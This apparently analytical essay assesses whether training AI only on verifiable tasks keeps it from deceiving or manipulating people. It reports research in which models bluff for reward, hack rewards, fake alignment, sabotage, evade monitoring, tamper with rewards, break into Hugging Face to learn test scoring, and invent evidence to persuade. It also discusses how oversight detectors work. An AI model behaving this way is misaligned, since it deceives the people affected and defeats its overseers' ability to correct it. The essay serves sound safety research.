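
Some tasks reward deception even if the verifier never makes a mistake. In poker, the rules determine who wins each pot, regardless of anyone's approval, yet players can still win more by bluffing.

Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and Ann holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. Only she knows which. She can bet $100, after which Bob can either match the bet or fold. If Ann bets only when she has the good hand, Bob will learn to fold whenever she bets. She then wins the $100 half the time, for an average of $50.

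Now suppose she also bets on half of her worthless hands, so that a third of her bets are bluffs. When Bob matches a bet, he risks $100 for a one-in-three chance of winning $200. On average he breaks even, so he does as well by matching as by folding. Ann averages $75 either way.

A program that plays both sides can learn to bluff from the chip counts alone. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, learned six-player poker by playing copies of itself, without human games to imitate, and it bluffs. A successful bluff is deception by the survey's definition, because the opponent forms a false belief, folds, and loses the pot. Bluffing requires no knowledge of psychology. In the example, the right number of bluffs depends only on the size of the pot and the bet.

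Deception can raise the score in this way only if the task includes a participant who lacks information that the system has and whose choices affect the score. Go has an opponent but no hidden information, and a proof checker makes no choices. Negotiation and trading meet both conditions, so developers who want to keep the first premise true should probably leave them out, even though a program can easily score them.

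Self-play between language models can bring back the incentive to deceive. In Absolute Zero, the proposer knows the answer to its problem and gets the most reward when the solver usually fails, so a slightly misleading hint could increase that reward. However, the proposer's comments seem to have helped the solver overall.

### When a checker can confirm only one answer

Most checkable work has no opponent, but much of it involves claims that a program can't confirm. A failed test shows that a piece of software has a bug, but passing a thousand tests does not show that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out how this difference affects training.

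The model reads a short Python function with a description of what it should do, and says whether the function is correct. Half of the functions are correct and half contain one planted error. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the function goes wrong. A checker runs the counterexample and gives a reward of r if it works and nothing if it doesn't. If the model answers "correct", it receives a reward of b without any check, even when the function is faulty and the answer is a bluff.

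For example, one function should return a + (n − 1)d, the nth term of a sequence that starts at a and rises by d each time. The faulty version uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. One valid counterexample is a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, for which the function returns 7 instead of 9. Before reinforcement learning, the model's most likely answer on this function was the bluff, although three of eight sampled answers contained a valid counterexample.

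(Bottman and Oblomkov had tests that could have exposed every bluff. They deliberately left these out of the reward, so that each faulty function could represent one whose error the available tests miss.)

The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose that k of the n answers about a faulty function are bluffs and the rest are attempts at a counterexample, and that the checker accepts a share p of the attempts. A bluff earns b and an attempt earns pr on average, so the group's average is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from what each kind of answer earns gives:

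bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

These always have opposite signs. Whatever the mix of answers, training favours attempts when pr is greater than b and bluffs when it is smaller. Honesty should therefore survive roughly when

p × r/b > 1

One of the code models had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning, so r/b had to exceed 1/0.735, or about 1.36. If the reward is 1 for "correct" and 1.25 for a working counterexample, an attempt at a counterexample earns only 0.92 on average, and bluffing becomes more common. If the reward for a working counterexample is 1.5, an attempt earns 1.10 on average, and bluffing should disappear.

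Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions: four with logic puzzles, two with code models, and one with school mathematics, where the answer "I don't know" earned the guaranteed reward. No run above the threshold ended with the model almost never giving the honest answer. Behavior during the runs was more complicated, for three reasons.

*Correct programs pull the other way.* On a correct program, "correct" is the right answer, and training rightly reinforces it. But the same network judges both kinds of program, so this also makes it more likely to call faulty ones correct. The fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

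p̃ × r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c)/(W_t × b)

Here p̃ is a version of p that gives more weight to functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. The correction term κ is the pull from correct programs relative to the push from faulty ones. W_o and W_t measure how unsettled the model's verdicts still are on correct and faulty programs, respectively. Each is a sum of h(1 − h), where h is the probability of answering "buggy". The value of h(1 − h) is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 if the model gives one verdict 99% of the time. The number c is the reward for the right verdict on a correct program minus the reward for the wrong one, and s is how strongly learning about one kind of program carries over to the other.

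For both code models, the correction initially raised the requirement on pr/b from 1 to about 2.1. The correction then shrinks as the model's verdicts on correct programs settle, so a run that starts with pr/b between these two values should become less honest at first and recover later. At a pr/b of 1.25, the code models' honesty fell almost to zero, then rose, and was still rising when training ended. In one run without correct programs in the training data, the dip disappeared. After ten steps, that model identified 92% of faulty programs, compared with 26% when correct programs were included. But by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy.

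*Attempts can improve soon enough for honesty to recover.* Below the threshold, bluffs replace attempts, but the remaining attempts improve because the checker rewards only valid ones. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, in which honesty recovers if p rises enough before the attempts run out. In one set of logic puzzles, all four runs that started at a pr/b of 0.95 fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. Over the same period, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised pr/b above 1. Honesty collapsed in every run that started at 0.80.

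A control experiment tested whether the improvement was responsible. It rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for getting better. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with a checker survived and two were undecided, while all nine random-reward runs collapsed.

*Too large a reward causes the opposite error.* Above a pr/b of about 2.2, the incentive to answer "buggy" should extend to correct programs. At 2, the two code models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct after 100 steps. At 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct. For these models, almost no reward size avoids both the early dip and the false reports of bugs. It may be better to start with a large reward and cut it once the model is good at finding evidence, which worked in the logic puzzles.

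The logic puzzles also offer some evidence that the models bluff instead of losing track of the truth. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activity. In ten models whose honesty had collapsed, the classifier still scored one kind of puzzle above the other almost perfectly, though the scores had shifted so far that the original cutoff no longer separated the two kinds.

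The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, training lasted at most 200 steps, and most of the code results come from one run each. The exact figures for the dip and the ceiling may not apply to larger models. The basic comparison between b and pr is more likely to apply, because it requires little more than a training method that reinforces above-average answers.

The clean solution is to set b to zero, so that only checked evidence earns a reward. Bottman and Oblomkov did this in some of the logic puzzles, where either answer can be proved, and the models stayed at least 90% honest. Formal mathematics works the same way, since AlphaProof earns credit only for a proof or disproof that Lean accepts. Software is harder because people also want to be told that a program has no bugs or that a system is secure, and tests can't confirm either. The first premise is therefore better supported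 for theorem proving than for programming, although people who make the argument often mention the two together.

### Cheating that spreads

Bluffing is one form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Passing a test without solving the problem is another. A checker that looks only at the final result reinforces cheating as strongly as honest work, as Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains. Models often find such loopholes without any prompting. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports this in four games, each with a different loophole.

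In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment as well as bad code. They gave a model synthetic documents about reward hacking, then trained it in real coding environments that the company used for its own models. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model learned to cheat and also became misaligned on every measure the researchers used. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious actors and engaged in sabotage.

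Preventing the hacking, *inoculation prompting*, and varied safety training with human feedback each reduced the problem. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that it does not learn to associate earning reward with disobedience. The safety training is awkward for anyone who wants a system without models of humans, because human feedback brings back the information about people that the verifier was supposed to make unnecessary.

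Whether reward hacking spreads to more serious misbehaviour seems to depend on the details of training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports cheating without the more serious misbehaviour when the training consists only of reinforcement learning. Earlier training on text about reward hacking may therefore have contributed to Anthropic's result. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), however, training a model on documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not stop the misalignment from spreading. Researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 of these documents, then on coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program early or copying in the expected answers.

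In a larger experiment, reported in August 2026 in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the task at hand.

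Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* points out that the model behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks unrelated to grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with such things if the prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The training seems to have made the model behave badly wherever it expected a score, but not in general.

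That is somewhat reassuring, because developers control the environments and can repair them. In a review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic hypothesizes that updated training environments caused a decline in biased reasoning across its released models. It also admits that its pre-release checks missed how serious the misalignment was.

### Models that aim at the reward

A model may pass tests without cheating and still have learned to do whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model represents the process that scores it and acts on its beliefs about what that process rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that is trying to do what they want.

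To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

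The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The late version was therefore very honest when it had learned that honesty earned reward, so a test that measured only honesty could easily have made it look trustworthy.

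Højmark and colleagues also tested beliefs with no moral content, such as whether the grader or the users prefer one of two equivalent ways of writing a loop. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more on average, while their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. Training a separate open model to hack its rewards raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

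The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the measurements cover only coding environments. The documents may also have affected the models in other ways. For instance, both sets made the early version more honest, probably because so much of their text was about honesty. Still, the late version's results are hard to explain unless it had become much more sensitive to what its grader rewards.

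Reward-seeking could lead a model to deceive people even if its reward involves no person. A model that has learned to work out what earns a high score can do the same with any grader, including a human. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive appears to have been to learn how the test was scored.

Models can also guess wrong about what a grader rewards. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise that it is in a safety test, where it should refuse dangerous instructions, but conclude that the test rewards obedience. Developers can sometimes read such reasoning, but a model may also act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Penalising what it writes may only make the problem harder to see.

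A reward that makes no reference to graders can still teach a model to think about them, partly because training reinforces whatever accompanies success. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait became more common because it tended to occur in high-quality attempts, even though the reward depended only on quality. A trait that tended to occur in poor attempts became rarer.

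How quickly a behaviour spreads also depends on how common it already is. According to a formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to f × A, where f is the share of attempts that contain it and A is how far the reward for those attempts exceeds the group's average.

Training on many environments favours strategies that work in all of them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trick useful in only one environment appears in 10% of attempts there, while reasoning about the grader appears in 1% of attempts in every environment and earns the same reward. With only that one environment, the trick initially spreads ten times as fast as reasoning about the grader. With 100 equally sized environments, the trick appears in only 0.1% of all attempts, and reasoning about the grader initially spreads ten times as fast as the trick.

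*Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model, where enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. This is a prediction from a toy model, but it is worrying for the proposal. A system meant to do important science presumably needs practice on a wide range of problems, and that variety may lead it to think about its grader.

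However, training can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs. In the *Trait Hitchhiking* simulation, a trait absent from every attempt did not spread, however useful it would have been. A language model has read about exams, teachers and people who cheat, so it can reason about graders from the start of reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero had no such ideas. A much more capable system trained from scratch might eventually work out that something is scoring it, but it would have to infer this from its tasks, and tasks such as proving theorems in group theory contain little evidence of a grader.

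## Does training on checkable tasks make models better at understanding and influencing people?

A system with no reason to deceive people may still be good at it. The second premise is that training on checkable tasks won't give a system this skill, because the tasks contain so little about people. Game-playing programs that learned without human data are the clearest test of this, since the games were their only possible source of information about how people behave.

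### Strong players, poor teammates

AlphaGo Zero could beat people without predicting them especially well because Go is purely competitive. When a human opponent makes a mistake that the program didn't predict, the program does better than it would have against the move it predicted, whereas in a cooperative game the same kind of mistake hurts both players.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive one, the program makes a move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human slips up. In the cooperative one, it aims for a shared reward of 8, the human slips up, and both get 1. (Shah is the researcher who later discussed STEM AI with Garrabrant.)

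Researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and make onion soup. One agent learned by self-play, another alongside a population of other agents, and a third with a program that imitated human players. The researchers built that program from about 16 recorded games per kitchen.

Sixty people then each played with one of the agents in five kitchens. The agent that had trained with the imitation human scored higher than both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but adapted poorly to people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way. They also predicted people's next moves poorly.

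Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the third agent had simply benefited from a less predictable partner, human-like or not, but they suggested that self-play across a much wider range of kitchens might close most of the gap. Later work makes that more plausible. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent practised with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In one kitchen, it did better with people than an expert human partner did. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens, and its agent beat earlier ones when paired with programs that imitate people.

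Variety among practice partners helps only if it covers what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose practice partners all made onion soup, the most efficient choice. When a human partner tried to make tomato soup, the agent ruined it. Nothing in its training had shown that a cook might prefer tomatoes, for example because they dislike onions.

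### Allies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe and need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must coordinate through their moves. One unit can support another's attack only if the support order matches the attack exactly, so two allies who each expect the other to lead will make no progress.

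In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tried a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games (78% after an adjustment for luck).

The results were different in the full seven-player game. A player who captures 18 of the 34 supply centres wins outright. In a draw, each player's score is the square of the number of centres it holds, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%. A single DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%. A single SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored only 1.1%.

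DORA therefore played well among copies of itself and slightly below average among players with human habits. But when the researchers trained DORA again from a different random start, one copy of either version scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other. Each version had settled on its own conventions, so DORA's difficulty with human-like players came partly from a general difficulty with players whose conventions it didn't know.

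Self-play did leave these programs poor at predicting people, as the second premise requires, but this was easily corrected with human data. In Overcooked, a handful of recorded games per kitchen was enough to produce a better teammate. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that penalises a Diplomacy program for straying too far from human play. The program predicts people's moves at least as well as one that only imitates them, and plays much better. A developer who built a powerful system without human data would therefore also have to stop anyone from adding some later to keep it poor at predicting people.

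DORA's two-player results also show a limit of the premise, because a system with no knowledge of people may be poor at manipulating them and still beat them in an open contest.

### Do reasoning models understand people better?

Language models already contain models of humans, so the question for them is whether training on checkable tasks makes those models of humans better or easier to use.

Researchers usually study this with tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know Anne moved the marble. Harder tests involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look.

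In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three such tests to nine language models. Five were *reasoning models*, which developers train, largely by RLVR, to write long chains of thought before answering. The other four answered more directly. HiToM has beliefs nested up to four levels deep and includes characters who lie. ToMATO has questions about conversations between role-playing language models, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the direct model, then the reasoning model.

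| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without and with reasoning | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, without and with reasoning | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

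The reasoning models scored higher in every pair on ToMBench, lower in every pair on ToMATO, and lower in three of the five pairs on HiToM. Models of this kind have made large gains in mathematics and programming, but what they learned there did not carry over reliably to questions about minds.

Longer reasoning often lowered models' scores on theory-of-mind tests. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues suggest that long reasoning helps in mathematics because a model can check its steps. A question about someone's beliefs offers less to check, so a model that keeps reconsidering may abandon a good first answer.

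The limit on output length may explain some of this. The researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so in some cases the model may have run out of room before it answered. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. That fits their explanation, but the score would also be expected to rise if unfinished answers were the problem.

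De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) report a more favourable result in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote new stories with small twists of the kind that had once made GPT-3 fail. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. Across the 14 questions with twists, Claude earned 71% of the available points with reasoning and 50% without.

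De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and probably doesn't give them new social abilities. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful manipulator needs to keep track of the victim's beliefs reliably.

The reasoning models also had a characteristic weakness. In another story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see it there after coming home, but no model got this right. In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

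Benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues took from earlier research show the same pattern. On one test, the reasoning model o1-preview answered every question about false beliefs correctly but only 36% of those about true beliefs. GPT-4o scored 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. o1-preview seems to have treated nearly every story as a trick. Its average was still higher, at 68% against 59.5%, so comparing only the averages would miss its weakness on true beliefs.

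### Teaching theory of mind on purpose

Results from small models suggest that theory of mind is not easy to train deliberately. If it were, models might also pick it up by accident while learning other things.

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) used RLVR to train a 7-billion-parameter model on theory-of-mind questions with known answers. The model's scores rose sharply on the kinds of questions it had practised. On OpenToM, a held-out test, every trained version scored between 57% and 62%, while the original model scored 59% when told to reason step by step.

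The version trained on HiToM also did best on the hardest questions. It correctly answered 73% of the questions with one level of belief and 94% of those with four, although it had never trained on four. A person tracking the characters' beliefs would show the opposite pattern, so the model had probably learned some regularity in how a program generates the stories.

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found another kind of shortcut. After similar training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's HiToM score rose from 41% to 79% while its answers became 88% shorter. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer mostly stopped giving meaningful reasons. The 7-billion-parameter models kept giving longer explanations, and the best of them tracked who knew what.

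Lu and colleagues report better generalisation than Sarangi and Salam do, perhaps because several of their tests use similar stories about characters moving objects. Training on social reasoning left their models' scores on school mathematics unchanged, so the two look like fairly separate skills at this size. They may be more closely connected in much larger models, just as training on code can help with mathematics.

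Both experiments also give reason to doubt the tests. One of Lu and colleagues' models, with only half a billion parameters, went from 24% to 86% on questions with four levels of belief. If a model that small can score so high, a high score is weak evidence that a system understands people. Measuring whether the system can change people's minds is a better test.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

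*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation. The researchers varied several factors separately, so they could estimate how much each one added to persuasion.

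| Change | Added persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.59 |
| A reward model for persuasion, added to open models | 2.32 |
| The same, added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.43 |

The reward model in the table predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the much larger GPT-4o. Because the reward model is a kind of human model, this gain supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that human modelling is close to manipulation.

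Other parts of the experiment fit their view less well. Information about the individual user hardly made the chatbots more persuasive. Chatbots that used psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than ones told only to be as persuasive as they could. Making many factual claims worked best, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

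Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare in advance. The models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further. After the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them, its lead was still 4.1 points.

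When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without these limits, it sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

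This counts against the second premise, which assumes that a system needs a good model of people to manipulate them. Much of a system's persuasiveness seems to come from speed and a large store of facts, and training on science and mathematics could improve both. If the transit-design system in Kumar and Garrabrant's example knew nothing about its judges but supported each design with 300 pages of metrics and arguments, the judges might approve a bad design because they couldn't check all the material. The independent audit would then be less reliable, even though the system wasn't trying to exploit the judges' weaknesses.

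These experiments only tested models that had learned from human writing, so the models already knew how to hold a conversation and which facts sound relevant. A theorem prover trained from random weights couldn't write a persuasive sentence. The experiments suggest that once a model has these basic skills, extra insight into the listener may add less to its persuasiveness than the amount of argument does.

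The effects also faded among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Training to persuade

Reinforcement learning can improve persuasion directly, without people. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained small models to change the opinions of other language models. One with 3 billion parameters became about as persuasive as much larger models, and its skill carried over to other types of listeners.

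Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, looked at what such training teaches. Their models played the prosecutor in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court, using a fixed list of evidence, and another language model played the juror. After three rounds, the juror stated how likely it was to convict. Leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

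r = μ₃ − μ₀

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of conviction and μ₃ is the final one. A stubborn juror started at 0.1, so a prosecutor who brought it to 0.9 earned 0.8.

Over 100 training steps, the average shift with stubborn jurors rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. The models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six. They also invented more in other settings, such as persuading a buyer to view a house, and became worse at recognising their own inventions as false.

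Some of what the trained models learned would probably not work on people. One model told the juror, "I urge you to update your belief", which suits a listener that reports its belief as a number. The models' invented claims might work on people, though, because Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were poor at detecting false claims.

No person took part in either training loop. A developer could truthfully advertise a system like Wei and colleagues' as improving by talking to other models, with no human feedback. To keep the second premise true, developers would have to leave out tasks with a simulated listener and games that reward bluffing, in addition to taking people out of training.

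### Why comparing released models can't settle it

These experiments measure the effects of scale and of training for persuasion. They do not isolate the effect of training on checkable tasks, because neither of the large studies varied how much mathematics or code the models had practised. Comparing reasoning models with their direct counterparts, as Gong and colleagues did, does not isolate this effect either, because of how the models in such pairs differ.

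The two versions of each Qwen3 model are the same trained network with its reasoning switched on or off, so comparing them measures the effect of thinking before answering but doesn't measure what RLVR did to the network. The same limit applies to Claude, and De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that Claude with its reasoning off is not the base model Anthropic started from.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are separate networks with a common base model, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training on checkable tasks. DeepSeek also trained R1 on writing and other general tasks, and rewarded it for answers that people tend to prefer. V3's training included material that an R1 model had written. OpenAI has published much less about how GPT-4o and o3 differ.

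Differences like these can be large. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiment included two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and apparently equal in size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.2 points the researchers estimated a hundredfold increase in computing power would add. If undisclosed changes to a single product can have that much effect, a gap of a few points between a reasoning model and its counterpart can't be attributed to RLVR.

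A fair test would start with several copies of one base model. Researchers would train some only on mathematics and code, give others an equal amount of unrelated training, and leave the rest unchanged. They would then test all the copies on theory of mind, allowing each the same amount of reasoning, and have them try to persuade real people. Repeating these tests at several stages of training would also help, since a steady rise is more convincing than a single difference. The developers of reasoning models could do this with their existing resources.

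### Current models

Most of the models in the theory-of-mind comparisons are now old. The newest that Gong and colleagues tested were o3, o4-mini, R1 and Qwen3, all from early 2025, and the newest that de Haan and colleagues tested was GPT-5. Developers have since released several stronger generations. Newer models may no longer get lost in long reasoning, so these results are a poor guide to how well a current reasoning model understands people.

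The persuasion results are more recent. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study included GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude was consistently the most persuasive model. In the study's last experiment, Claude and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a conversation about something else, while the fundraisers raised them by less than 7 pence. Newer models are probably at least as persuasive.

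The second premise is false for language models as people actually build them, because they are already better than experts at changing people's minds in text. RLVR may have contributed little to this skill. Cheng and You note that OpenAI had already classified the persuasive abilities of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, as a medium risk. It is still plausible that extra training on mathematics and code adds little to a model's existing skill with people. A developer could accept this weaker claim and prefer such training to training on sales calls, but the resulting system would not be ignorant of people. To build one that is, the developer would have to start without human text, as with AlphaGo Zero and DORA.

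## Are systems trained without human guidance easier or harder to oversee?

Overseers looking inside a system that started without human text could watch for any thought about people at all, which is a fairly simple target. But the system would have worked out its own way of reasoning, and they might not be able to follow it. Garrabrant and Shah weighed these two effects in their 2021 conversation.

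### A clearer line

By then, Garrabrant still thought that modelling people was close to manipulating them, but had come to care more about whether an inspector could tell the two apart. Garrabrant thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a superintelligent system is thinking about physics or about people, but saw no hope of telling whether a system that is thinking about people is trying to manipulate them.

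A doctor deciding how to break bad news and a fraudster deciding which story to tell both predict what the listener will believe and how she will react. An inspector who could see only those predictions would struggle to tell the doctor from the fraudster. If developers ban all modelling of people, the inspector only has to detect whether a system is modelling people, without judging its purpose.

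Oversight could be much easier for a system that should never think about people, such as a physics system. Suppose a general assistant has 100,000 thoughts about its users in a day, and 100 of them are manipulative. A detector that catches 90% of the manipulative thoughts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 1,089 alarms, of which only 90 are real. If the physics system had 100,000 thoughts about people, any one of them would be a reason to switch it off, so even a detector that missed most of them would be enough.

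A system that knew nothing about humans would also find it harder to hide from them. Hubinger doubts that transparency tools can catch a system that is actively trying to fool them, but a system with no information about its inspectors would have little idea what they were looking for.

Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee if its work is close to manipulation, but was much more optimistic about oversight in general. For example, overseers can search a network for activity that accompanies deception, or work out what the system would have done in other circumstances.

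It is not obvious what kinds of reasoning about agents to allow. Someone in the audience asked about decision theory, the study of rational choice. A system that reasons about agents in general, without knowing that humans exist, could still conclude that some agent is running it, and attack that agent. Garrabrant found this scary, though less so than a system that models people, and worried that every very powerful system might need to reason about agents. Shah would forbid such reasoning.

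Shah's version of the line would rule out a good deal, including DORA, the self-taught Diplomacy program, which has to consider what other players will do. Game theory is ordinary mathematics, and Lean can check a theorem about bluffing as easily as one about prime numbers, so developers who wanted to enforce the line would have to remove parts of mathematics from the training problems.

### The cost of grading only results

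If trainers grade only a system's results, their grades can contain very little information about people. Shah pointed out that if they also correct its reasoning, the corrections will carry information about human thinking, unless there is a correct way to judge reasoning that has nothing to do with humans. In Shah's made-up figures, such corrections might multiply the human information in a system by ten in physics, but add 1% in sales or marketing, because that work already involves a lot of information about people.

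So the fields where a system without models of humans is possible are also the ones where process feedback compromises it most. Shah had not appreciated this before the conversation and came away slightly more interested in Garrabrant's approach.

Giving a system feedback only on its final answers, and not on its reasoning, avoids teaching it what its supervisors find convincing, but they may not know how it reaches those answers. Garrabrant compared this kind of training to evolution, because developers search through a huge range of possible ways to reason and keep whatever gets the right answers. The search might find a system with aims of its own that happened to produce right answers during training. Human guidance narrows the search to reasoning that people recognise.

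Garrabrant argued that the two dangers differ in kind, so researchers should try to reduce both and see which is easier to reduce. Garrabrant did not claim to know which was greater, but conceded at one point that the lack of process feedback might obviously be the larger risk.

A system can get process feedback without people providing it, as AlphaGo Zero does from its tree search. This keeps human information out of the feedback, but it doesn't make the system's reasoning easier to follow, because the search favours moves that win, whether or not anyone can understand them.

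### When ignorance stops protecting anyone

Shah mostly accepted the safety case for a system somewhat more capable than humans. To turn on its developers successfully, a system would have to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. That requires predicting what the developers will notice and how they will respond, which a system with no information about people could hardly do.

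Shah was far more worried about STEM AI than about systems trained under human guidance, once systems become vastly more capable. A STEM AI with goals would probably seek more resources, since these help with almost any goal. It would then have a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and it could learn about them very quickly. Developers who had relied on its ignorance of people would have no safeguard left. With a system trained under human guidance, they could at least hope that it was really trying to help them. Garrabrant, who meant the proposal to be temporary, didn't dispute this.

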